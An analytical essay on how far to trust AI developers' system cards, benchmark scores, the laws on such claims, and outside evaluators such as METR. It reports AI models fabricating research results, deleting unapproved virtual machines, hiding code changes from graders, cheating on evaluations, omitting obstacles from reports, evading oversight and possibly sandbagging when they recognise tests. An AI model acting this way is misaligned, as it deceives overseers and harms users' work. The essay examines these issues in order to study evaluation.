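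A correction of a few words can matter to anyone who wants to repeat a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 originally reported that one test had a limit of one million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Six days after the card's date, Anthropic changed this to "an unlimited token budget". An outsider who followed the original description might have got a lower score and suspected Anthropic of inflating its own.

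Anthropic also reported lowering Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 74.72% to 74.01%. Improved software had found nine more questions that the model had answered in ways the test didn't intend, and Anthropic marked those answers wrong. The company rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so the other single-agent scores may still be slightly too high.

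OpenAI revised GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, 19 days after launch because it had set up the original runs incorrectly. Its notice doesn't give the old scores or explain the mistake, so a reader who had quoted one of them can't tell how wrong it was. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also edited the model's system card on launch day, changing a statement that AI self-improvement was coming to one that it might happen one day.

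A system card with many corrections shouldn't count against its developer, because a lack of corrections may mean either that a card has no errors or that nobody checked it.

### Why admissions deserve more weight

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 card that it had seen the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in the company's own work. It disclosed this when it was about to sell the model to people who would use it for research and programming. In one case, the model edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not. In another, a user authorised it to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran the cleanup on three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work.

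A reader should give a developer's unfavourable statement about its own model more weight than a favourable one, because the company had little reason to publish it unless it was true. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some strength. The reader also thinks the developer would advertise that strength 90% of the time if the model had it and 40% of the time if it did not, perhaps because one test out of several happened to show it. By Bayes' rule, the advertisement raises the reader's confidence only to 49%.

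Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of some fault. The developer would admit the fault 30% of the time if it existed, and would report it by mistake 1% of the time if it didn't. An admission would then raise the reader's confidence in the fault to 93%, while silence would lower it only to 23%. So even a secretive company's admissions are strong evidence of a fault, but its silence is very weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

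Recent cards contain a fair number of these admissions. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but makes up facts slightly more often, and that it gave a surprising number of confident answers when it was unsure. On its website, Anthropic describes training exercises in which Claude hid code changes from the automated system that graded its work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had weaker resistance to jailbreaks and were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. Those omissions matter to anyone who uses an agent to write software without supervision.

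Some bad news in a system card serves the developer's interest. In one test, OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI published this comparison when it was launching Astra, and Sol's poor result helps promote the new model, so the comparison deserves about the same weight as any other favourable result. OpenAI also said in the card that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. That disclosure does go against the company's interest, because it makes the model being launched look worse than its predecessor.

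### Whether candour earns too much trust

A company's admission that its model hallucinates is no evidence that it ran its coding tests fairly, so it would be a mistake to trust the rest of a system card because the company admits several faults in it. The company may have admitted only the faults that customers would soon discover anyway. By the calculation above, readers could infer little from its silence about other faults.

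A system card can also disclose a bad result without drawing attention to it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes safety results that had got worse, including the handling of self-harm risks. Anthropic reported these declines, but the CAISS researchers thought it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. They called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and considered the problem common to leading developers. They also said that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, so a company can become less open about one subject while remaining candid about others.

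Developers often admit that a model misbehaved but add that the behaviour is rare. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6's cheating. Anthropic reported that fewer than 0.01% of the Opus 5 responses it monitored inside the company involved attempts to get around restrictions or to gain access the model shouldn't have. A rate of 0.01% would mean 10,000 incidents in 100 million responses, so readers also need to know how many incidents there were and how serious they were.

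Disclosing a problem also doesn't fix it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* credits OpenAI for disclosing in its launch material, where people would see it, that Astra had attempted to evade oversight, but points out that the company was still selling a model with an unsolved problem.

Still, admissions should raise a reader's trust in the rest of the card a little, because someone at the company had to look for the fault and someone else had to approve its publication. Publishing an outside result that contradicts the company's own is a better sign. OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the card also included an evaluation by Sequitur Research that found large improvements. A reader who saw only OpenAI's own tests would have been more reassured. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised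 some tests and held back.

### What an outsider needs to repeat a test

OpenAI's description of CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, is one of the more complete in the GPT-5.6 card. The company gives the benchmark version, says which of two standard prompts it used, and states that it averaged three attempts and didn't let the model see the applications' source code. It also discloses that technical problems limited it to 34 of the 40 tasks, but it doesn't identify the six it left out. A model that solved all 34 could score anywhere from 85% to 100% on the full test.

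OpenAI discloses how it adjusts scores for answer length on the professional version of HealthBench, which makes the scores easier to check. Longer answers tend to earn more marks, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the adjustment. Deducting 3.5 points (1,185 / 500 × 1.47) gives the published score of 64.7. Readers who prefer long answers can use the unadjusted score.

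To repeat a test properly, an outsider needs all of the following:

- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on
- the version of the benchmark, the number of items, and any that the developer removed or repaired
- the full prompt, and the harness with its version and tools
- the reasoning effort and temperature, and any limits on tokens, steps or time
- the memory and processing power available, for tests that run software
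- whether the model could use the internet, and which sites the developer blocked
- the number of runs, and the rule that turned them into one score
- the grading program, or the AI model that did the grading and its instructions

Most of this would fit in a few lines per benchmark, and the developer already has it from running the test. Anthropic gives some of it in an appendix to the Opus 5 card, which contains the blocklists for two tests and harness details for another. But even long cards can lack basic settings, and Reuel and colleagues found none in the developers' entries they examined. Results for each item would be even more useful, because they would show which tasks caused the difference if an outsider's score came out 5 points lower.

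Whatever else a developer discloses about a private test, outsiders can't fully check the score without the questions. The developer can have good reasons for keeping them secret, such as customers' privacy or the risk that future models will train on them. It can still publish the number of questions, how it chose them and a few examples, and let an outside evaluator run the full set. *The novelty exposed* recommends that developers say explicitly what they can't disclose, so that readers know which part of a comparison they can't check.

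## What the law requires of published claims

A published score is more credible if the developer would face heavy penalties for a false one. Several laws impose such penalties, but they cover different kinds of claims. Scores for coding and computer use fall mainly under general advertising law, while newer AI laws mostly concern severe risks. Securities law also matters when a developer sells shares.

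### Evidence before the claim

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. In a policy statement on advertising, the FTC (1984) requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before they publish it. A company that publishes a claim without that basis breaks the law even if the claim later proves true, though the FTC will often decide not to sue in that case.

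What counts as reasonable evidence depends on the type of claim, the harm a false one would do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field expect. A company must have at least as much evidence as it advertises, so one that says "tests prove" needs tests that prove the claim. It also needs evidence for any claim its advertisement reasonably implies.

A benchmark score is an objective claim, whereas "our most capable model yet" may be too vague to count as one. Usually the developer has run the test and can show the result, so the harder question is what the score implies. A buyer might take 80% on a coding benchmark to mean that the model will fix about 80% of similar problems in the buyer's own software, and few developers have evidence for that. But when an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC (1983) asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand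 it, and professional programmers may not read the score that way.

The FTC also holds that fine print may not correct a misleading headline. So OpenAI's footnote about the harness behind Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 might not be enough, since at least one news site repeated the comparison without the footnote. But the FTC wouldn't necessarily win a case, because OpenAI disclosed its settings and had a sensible argument for them.

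### An accuracy rate from the wrong kind of text

The FTC's action against Workado, a small Arizona company, closely parallels a benchmark dispute. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on summaries of academic articles and got the 98.3% figure from tests on academic text.

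Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing, but the company hadn't tested the tool on that. The students had tested non-academic text, and their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written samples was 74.5%. The model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written text.

The FTC objected that the 98.3% figure didn't apply to how customers used the product, but didn't allege that anyone had invented it. US advertising law can therefore apply to an accurate score if the test conditions were unsuitable. However, Workado settled, so no court tested the FTC's reasoning.

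The FTC was itself careless with the numbers. The model caught 53.2% of AI-written text, but when the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text, and one of its officials said the tool did no better than a coin toss. If half the texts were AI-written and both figures come from the same test, the model must also have recognised about 96% of the human-written ones, whereas a coin toss would get about half of them right.

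The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) sets out a settlement that bars Workado for 20 years from advertising how well its detection products work unless it has reliable evidence. The company must keep that evidence and post a description of it online within a day of making a claim. A similar duty would help readers of launch tables.

The announced terms did not include a fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but breaking a final order can cost up to $53,088 per violation. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $53,088 every 25 seconds. Fines for multiple violations can add up, but the publicity and years of supervision would probably worry a large developer more.

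### Claims to have beaten a rival

Launch tables usually compare a new model with competitors' models, so those competitors may have a claim under the Lanham Act, a US federal law that lets a company sue a rival for false advertising. According to *advertising basics*, a guide by the law firm Kilpatrick Stockton, the company suing must show that the deception was likely to influence buyers and reduce its sales or goodwill.

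A company that sues a rival over an advertisement must normally prove the claim false. But if the advertiser said that tests prove its product superior, the company suing need only show that the tests don't prove it. In 1992, a federal appeals court upheld an order against Quaker State, which had advertised that tests proved its motor oil protected engines better than other leading brands. The tests showed that the oil reached engine parts faster, but not that it protected them better.

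A developer could make the same mistake with a benchmark. If it publishes a table of two models' scores on a named test, it claims little more than that the models got those scores. If it cites the table to prove that it sells the best model for software engineering, the tests have to support that much broader claim. Broken tasks or different harnesses would then help a rival's case against the developer.

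Small leads would also be hard to defend. Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, another law firm's guide, advises that tests should fit the specific claim and that results should be statistically significant at the 95% level. If two models scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, one would need to lead by about 7 points to meet that standard, unless the developer had question-by-question results that justified a smaller lead. In OpenAI's table, Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.9 points on FrontierCode. By the same calculation, a lead that small would be significant only on a test with about 22,000 tasks, if models simply pass or fail each task.

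European law is stricter about which comparisons a company may make. Directive 2006/114/EC allows a company to compare its product with a competitor's only if the comparison is objective and covers features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". A comparison on a private benchmark might fail because nobody else can verify it, and a table showing only the tests its developer won might not be representative. Each EU country enforces the directive itself, so penalties vary by country.

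Developers have a strong reason not to sue each other over such claims. They all publish similar tables, so a company that attacked a rival's methods in court would have to defend its own.

### When investors rely on the claim

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before the sale, it had to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

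Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for any important false statement in its registration statement, the document it files before offering securities to the public. The company is also liable for leaving out facts that investors need to avoid being misled, and in both cases it is liable even if the mistake was honest. Suing over a false statement in a launch post is harder because, under the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, investors must show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that the statement caused their losses.

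The sums are much larger than in an advertising case. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If a false statement in the filing came to light and the price fell to $73, investors could claim up to $10 a share, or $9.8 billion in total. Section 11 excludes any part of the purchase price above the offering price when measuring losses, so investors who paid $99 on the first day couldn't claim for a fall from $99 to $83.

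A court would ask whether the false statement mattered to a reasonable investor. An error of one point on a single benchmark probably wouldn't matter, but a large false lead over competitors might. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced and capable models, so it would struggle to argue that investors don't care about capability.

International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes one of the filing's bold claims, that Claude has had "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". This is more specific than calling a product "leading", but whether it is true depends on how one measures adoption.

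SEC staff can ask a company to substantiate such claims while privately reviewing its draft filings, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains. Anthropic submitted its first draft in June 2026 and amended it five times before publishing the filing in October. The SEC normally releases its correspondence with the company some weeks after the sale, so outsiders may later learn whether it questioned any claims about capability.

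Securities law also encourages companies to admit weaknesses. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic warned investors about models recognising when the company is testing them. It said this "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". But companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning in a prospectus is somewhat weaker evidence of a problem than the same admission in a launch post. Legal caution doesn't explain everything, though, since Anthropic spent about 80 pages of its draft on risks, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, spent about 38 in a prospectus of similar length.

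These rules don't apply equally to every developer. OpenAI had not gone public when Anthropic listed, so it had no public registration statement for investors to sue over. The anti-fraud rule still covers what OpenAI tells private investors.

### Laws written for the most powerful models

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act deal with AI developers directly.

| Law | In force | What developers must publish | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
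|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar safety information | New York's attorney general, with a new oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | A summary of the training data | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

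SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a very capable model trained with fewer falls outside it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. Their transparency reports must summarise how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how far outside evaluators were involved. These developers may redact trade secrets and some security details. A system card can serve as the report.

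SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable ones made in good faith. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack with little human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

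A developer that published a falsely low score on a test of biological weapons knowledge could violate SB 53. This is useful because developers benefit from low scores on such tests. A falsely high score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, usually wouldn't violate SB 53. Scores on some tests, such as those that measure how well a model finds software flaws, can fall under both SB 53 and advertising law.

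The penalties are small for the largest companies. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. SB 53 doesn't set up a state laboratory to repeat developers' tests, so California's attorney general would probably depend on whistleblowers, outside researchers or documents obtained in an investigation.

The EU AI Act gives regulators more power to check scores. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them for "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. They must also keep technical documentation that describes their evaluation methods and results, and give it to the Commission on request. This documentation may well include ordinary benchmark results, since it covers more than dangerous abilities, but the developer doesn't have to publish it.

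Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking these rules or for giving it false or incomplete information. The maximum fine would be roughly $1 billion for a company with revenue of about $33 billion, which was Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The Commission can also demand access to a model, test it or appoint experts to do so, and restrict its sale. Exaggerating a coding score in a launch post wouldn't necessarily break the AI Act, but giving the Commission the same false figure would be much riskier.

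The EU's code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the Commission a report on each model's systemic risks and to make their evaluations rigorous and reproducible. They only have to publish a summary, and only if that helps to assess or reduce those risks. Signing is voluntary. In 2025, Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both must still obey the Act.

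### What authorities have done so far

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The subpoenas followed several cases in which the companies' models had hacked into websites. They do not mean the FTC has found that either company broke the law.

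The FTC also asked for some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* says the investigation covers misleading claims about safety or capabilities, but that is the newspaper's wording, not the FTC's. Neither report mentions benchmark scores.

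In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a smaller AI company, over a figure much like a benchmark score. The company sold AI software to hospitals and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general considered the figure probably inaccurate, and the company denied wrongdoing. Under the settlement, if the company advertises such a rate again, it must either explain what the rate means and how it was calculated or hire an independent auditor to check it.

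As of early December 2026, no authority is publicly known to have penalised a leading developer over a benchmark score. This is only weak evidence that the scores comply with the law, because the FTC expects to keep most investigations into the evidence behind advertising claims private until they finish, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

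## What outside evaluators add, and how independent they are

Regulators have done little about benchmark scores so far, so outside evaluators do most of the checking. Some need only a paid account with the developer. Others need the developer's unreleased models, internal data or consent to publish, and the developer can attach conditions to any of these.

### Four kinds of outside testing

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis mostly rerun public benchmarks on models already on sale. Their great advantage is that they can publish a disappointing score without the developer's permission. But they usually get the model no earlier than customers do, and with the same safeguards. One exception is Claude Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis tested before its launch, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic must have allowed this.

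ARC Prize certifies scores on its own ARC-AGI tests through a programme called ARC Prize Verified. It recognises only results from its official testing on hidden tasks, whose answers developers can't easily train on. Certified models get a badge and a place on its leaderboard. ARC Prize has also recruited four professors, including the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, to audit how it runs the tests.

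METR tests some models before release by agreement with their developers. It may see a model's hidden reasoning, a version without safeguards, and records of how the company's staff use AI. METR relies on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses many free tokens that the companies provide. METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

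The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, are government bodies, so they don't need developers' money. But governments have their own interests. CAISI has compared Chinese models with American ones, and a Chinese developer could reasonably ask whether CAISI wanted a particular result. CAISI's record is fairly reassuring, since its GPQA Diamond results matched the scores DeepSeek and Z.ai had published.

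| Arrangement | Access | Funding | Control over publication | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning public tests (Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis) | Usually what any customer can buy | Mixed; OpenAI paid for FrontierMath | The tester | Usually days to months after launch |
| Certified scores (ARC Prize) | The model, tested on hidden tasks | Donations, some from AI developers | The foundation | Sometimes before launch, as with o3 |
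| Testing by agreement (METR) | Unreleased models and internal data | Donations, plus free tokens | METR, but developers can remove confidential material | Before launch, or months into a model's internal use |
| Government testing (UK institute, CAISI) | From downloadable models to ones with safeguards off | Taxpayers | The agency, though some results appear in developers' system cards | From before launch to about three months after |

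### A measurement that METR would not endorse

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR calculates it by estimating how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

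Sol repeatedly cheated during METR's evaluation. In one task, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which Sol cheated.

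| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. Long tasks give the best evidence of where a strong model's success rate falls to 50%. Sol cheated on so many of these tasks that discarding those runs left METR with no data for several of them.

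METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement of Sol's abilities. It could have published 11.3 hours, the result of its usual method, without comment. According to Transformer, that figure would have put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

An ordinary percentage score would be less sensitive to how cheating is counted. If a model cheated in a tenth of its runs, counting those runs as successes instead of failures could raise its score by at most 10 points. That is still more than most leads in launch tables. A developer that doesn't look for cheating will publish the higher score without knowing it. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so two honest testers could find different rates.

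Despite the failed measurement, METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR based these judgements on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An outside evaluation can therefore depend on developer-reported scores, and in that case treating the two as separate confirmations counts some evidence twice.

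METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had itself found and reported similar incidents of misbehaviour, which suggests that it would also notice something worse. This argument is weaker for a model that hides what it is doing, and METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer points out that Apollo Research, another evaluator with early access, found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access because a deceptive model might behave well only when it knows someone is testing it.

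### The terms METR works under

METR tested Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post before publication. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential information and not interfere with the conclusions. The review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

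A developer's right to block publication undermines the published reports less than one might expect. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is riskier than its developer says, and suppose an evaluator would reach a reassuring verdict on 90% of the safer models and 30% of the riskier ones. By Bayes' rule, a reassuring report should lower the reader's estimate to 12.5%, whether or not the developer could have blocked a worrying one.

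The harm comes from unpublished reports. If readers know that an evaluation took place and that the developer blocks every worrying verdict, they should raise their estimate of the chance of a problem from 30% to 75% when no report appears. If they think there was only an even chance of an evaluation, they should raise it only to 40%. A developer that can block a report therefore has good reason to keep the evaluation secret. Evaluators could remove much of that advantage by announcing each evaluation when it starts.

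For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But any of them could have withdrawn, without the public being told, at any point before it agreed to release its private information. All four stayed, so readers may have missed nothing in this case, but they could not have known if a fifth company had left.

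The calculation above also assumes that the evaluator reports exactly what it found. METR admits that it depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected some of its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. Most careful writers would leave out such weak claims, but an evaluator that does so only when they are unflattering will make companies look a little better than they are.

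METR has published severe criticism of Anthropic, which is evidence that it doesn't only want to please the company. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

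### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work but gave it free tokens.

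METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single measure of ability.

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
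|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR couldn't tell which was right.

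Some of the scores were for models that Anthropic had not released, so nobody else could have made this estimate. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that the rate of progress had barely changed. But Anthropic supplied the scores, so METR's assessment is better evidence of what the scores imply than of how well Anthropic measured them.

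METR also asked Anthropic employees about their productivity in interviews and informal polls. Those who used the company's most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure is far above METR's estimate for the company's overall progress. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

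Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But the terms let METR disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow its progress, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

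ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the acceleration would hurt the company commercially and show others how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. This argument is serious, but it is also convenient for a company with trade secrets.

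*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, asks how to make outside evaluations useful now that important AI companies have promised to let evaluators in. METR's experience supports the claim in the title. METR had unusually deep access, but its researchers and Anthropic's could still interpret much of the hidden evidence in more than one way. The public got METR's conclusion, which is worth more than Anthropic's word alone, but too little of the data for anyone else to test it.

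METR's access exposed a discrepancy that outsiders without it could not have found. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version of that risk report, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

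The public statement was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but it made Anthropic sound more certain than it was. This mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though METR still agreed that the models' catastrophic risk was low. A figure just below a limit deserves suspicion, as the Gujarat pollution audits showed, but Anthropic itself had given METR the figures that revealed the problem.

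### A hacking test that supported OpenAI's rating

Outside tests can also confirm what a developer says. OpenAI rated the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" under its safety policy. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The institute had secured the network and left no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's rating.

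This is stronger evidence than Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, which OpenAI measured itself. The institute doesn't sell the model, so an alarming result wouldn't help it advertise a product. But some of the test conditions favored the models. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute also turned off the models' safeguards, as OpenAI had for ExploitBench.

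The report on Astra appeared almost three months after the model's launch. By then, OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why outsiders often cannot repeat a test

A developer's safeguards can make a public model almost impossible to test in some subjects. Anthropic screened every prompt to Claude Fable 5 for questions about hacking, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. Testers using Anthropic's API got a refusal for flagged questions, and could choose to send them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic's apps sent flagged questions to Opus 4.8 automatically and showed this only in a separate log, so a careless tester could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

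Vals AI published Fable 5's scores both with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused and with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8's help, ranking second, and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, ranking 94th. If both figures come from the same answers, Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct ones. Across all of Vals AI's tests, counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

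None of these scores fully measures the model. The higher one combines answers from two models, and the lower one counts a refusal as not knowing the answer. Anthropic can also adjust its screening at any time, so a careful rerun a month later might give a different result.

Anthropic also required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. ARC Prize refused to run its certified tests on those terms because Anthropic would have held copies of the hidden questions. A test stops being hidden if anyone at any developer adds the stored prompts to training data, even by accident.

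Good tests are also expensive. ARC Prize's 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $357,000 in total. Creating new tasks can cost more than running the model, particularly now that the best models can finish work that takes a person days. If an evaluator wanted 50 tasks that each take an expert 100 hours, and paid three experts $100 an hour each to attempt every task, it would spend $1.5 million before testing any model.

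Developers release new models faster than evaluators can study them closely. As of early November 2026, METR had listed only two summaries of pre-release evaluations that year, for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Evaluators with limited staff have to choose which models to test, and a developer that controls access can influence that choice.

Developers also help pay for some of the tests. Five of them donated to ARC Prize to support ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says that donations don't affect testing or scores, and consistent with this, it published a score for Astra far below the one in OpenAI's launch table. Sponsorship could still influence which abilities a foundation tests, which an academic panel would find much harder to detect than a wrong score. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) see a wider conflict of interest, because the companies that make and sell AI also help design and promote the evaluations.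 The same results then serve as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation.

### Common settings and joint reports

Many disputes over scores would disappear if developers used the same settings. For SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic averaged 25 runs for Claude Opus 4.6 and five for Claude Opus 4.7, while OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 tasks. Developers could agree on the tasks, harness and number of runs for each public benchmark and publish their results in a joint report. This would be cheap, and each company would have a reason to check its rivals' figures. But companies that choose tests together may choose ones that make them all look good.

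Because a common harness can put some models at a disadvantage, testers could publish a second score using the developer's own harness, as ARC Prize plans to do. An outside organisation could run both tests before launch if developers submitted their models about a week early. It would have to promise in advance to publish whatever it found and confirm that customers received the same model it had tested. With o3, customers received a different model from the one submitted.

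### Pooled funding

With pooled funding, evaluators wouldn't depend on any one developer for money. The Gujarat experiment couldn't show whether central payment alone would be enough, and METR's experience suggests it wouldn't. METR takes no money from AI companies, yet it says its need for good relationships with them affected its work, because they can still decide who sees their unreleased models. A pool would help more if developers had to accept whichever qualified evaluator it assigned.

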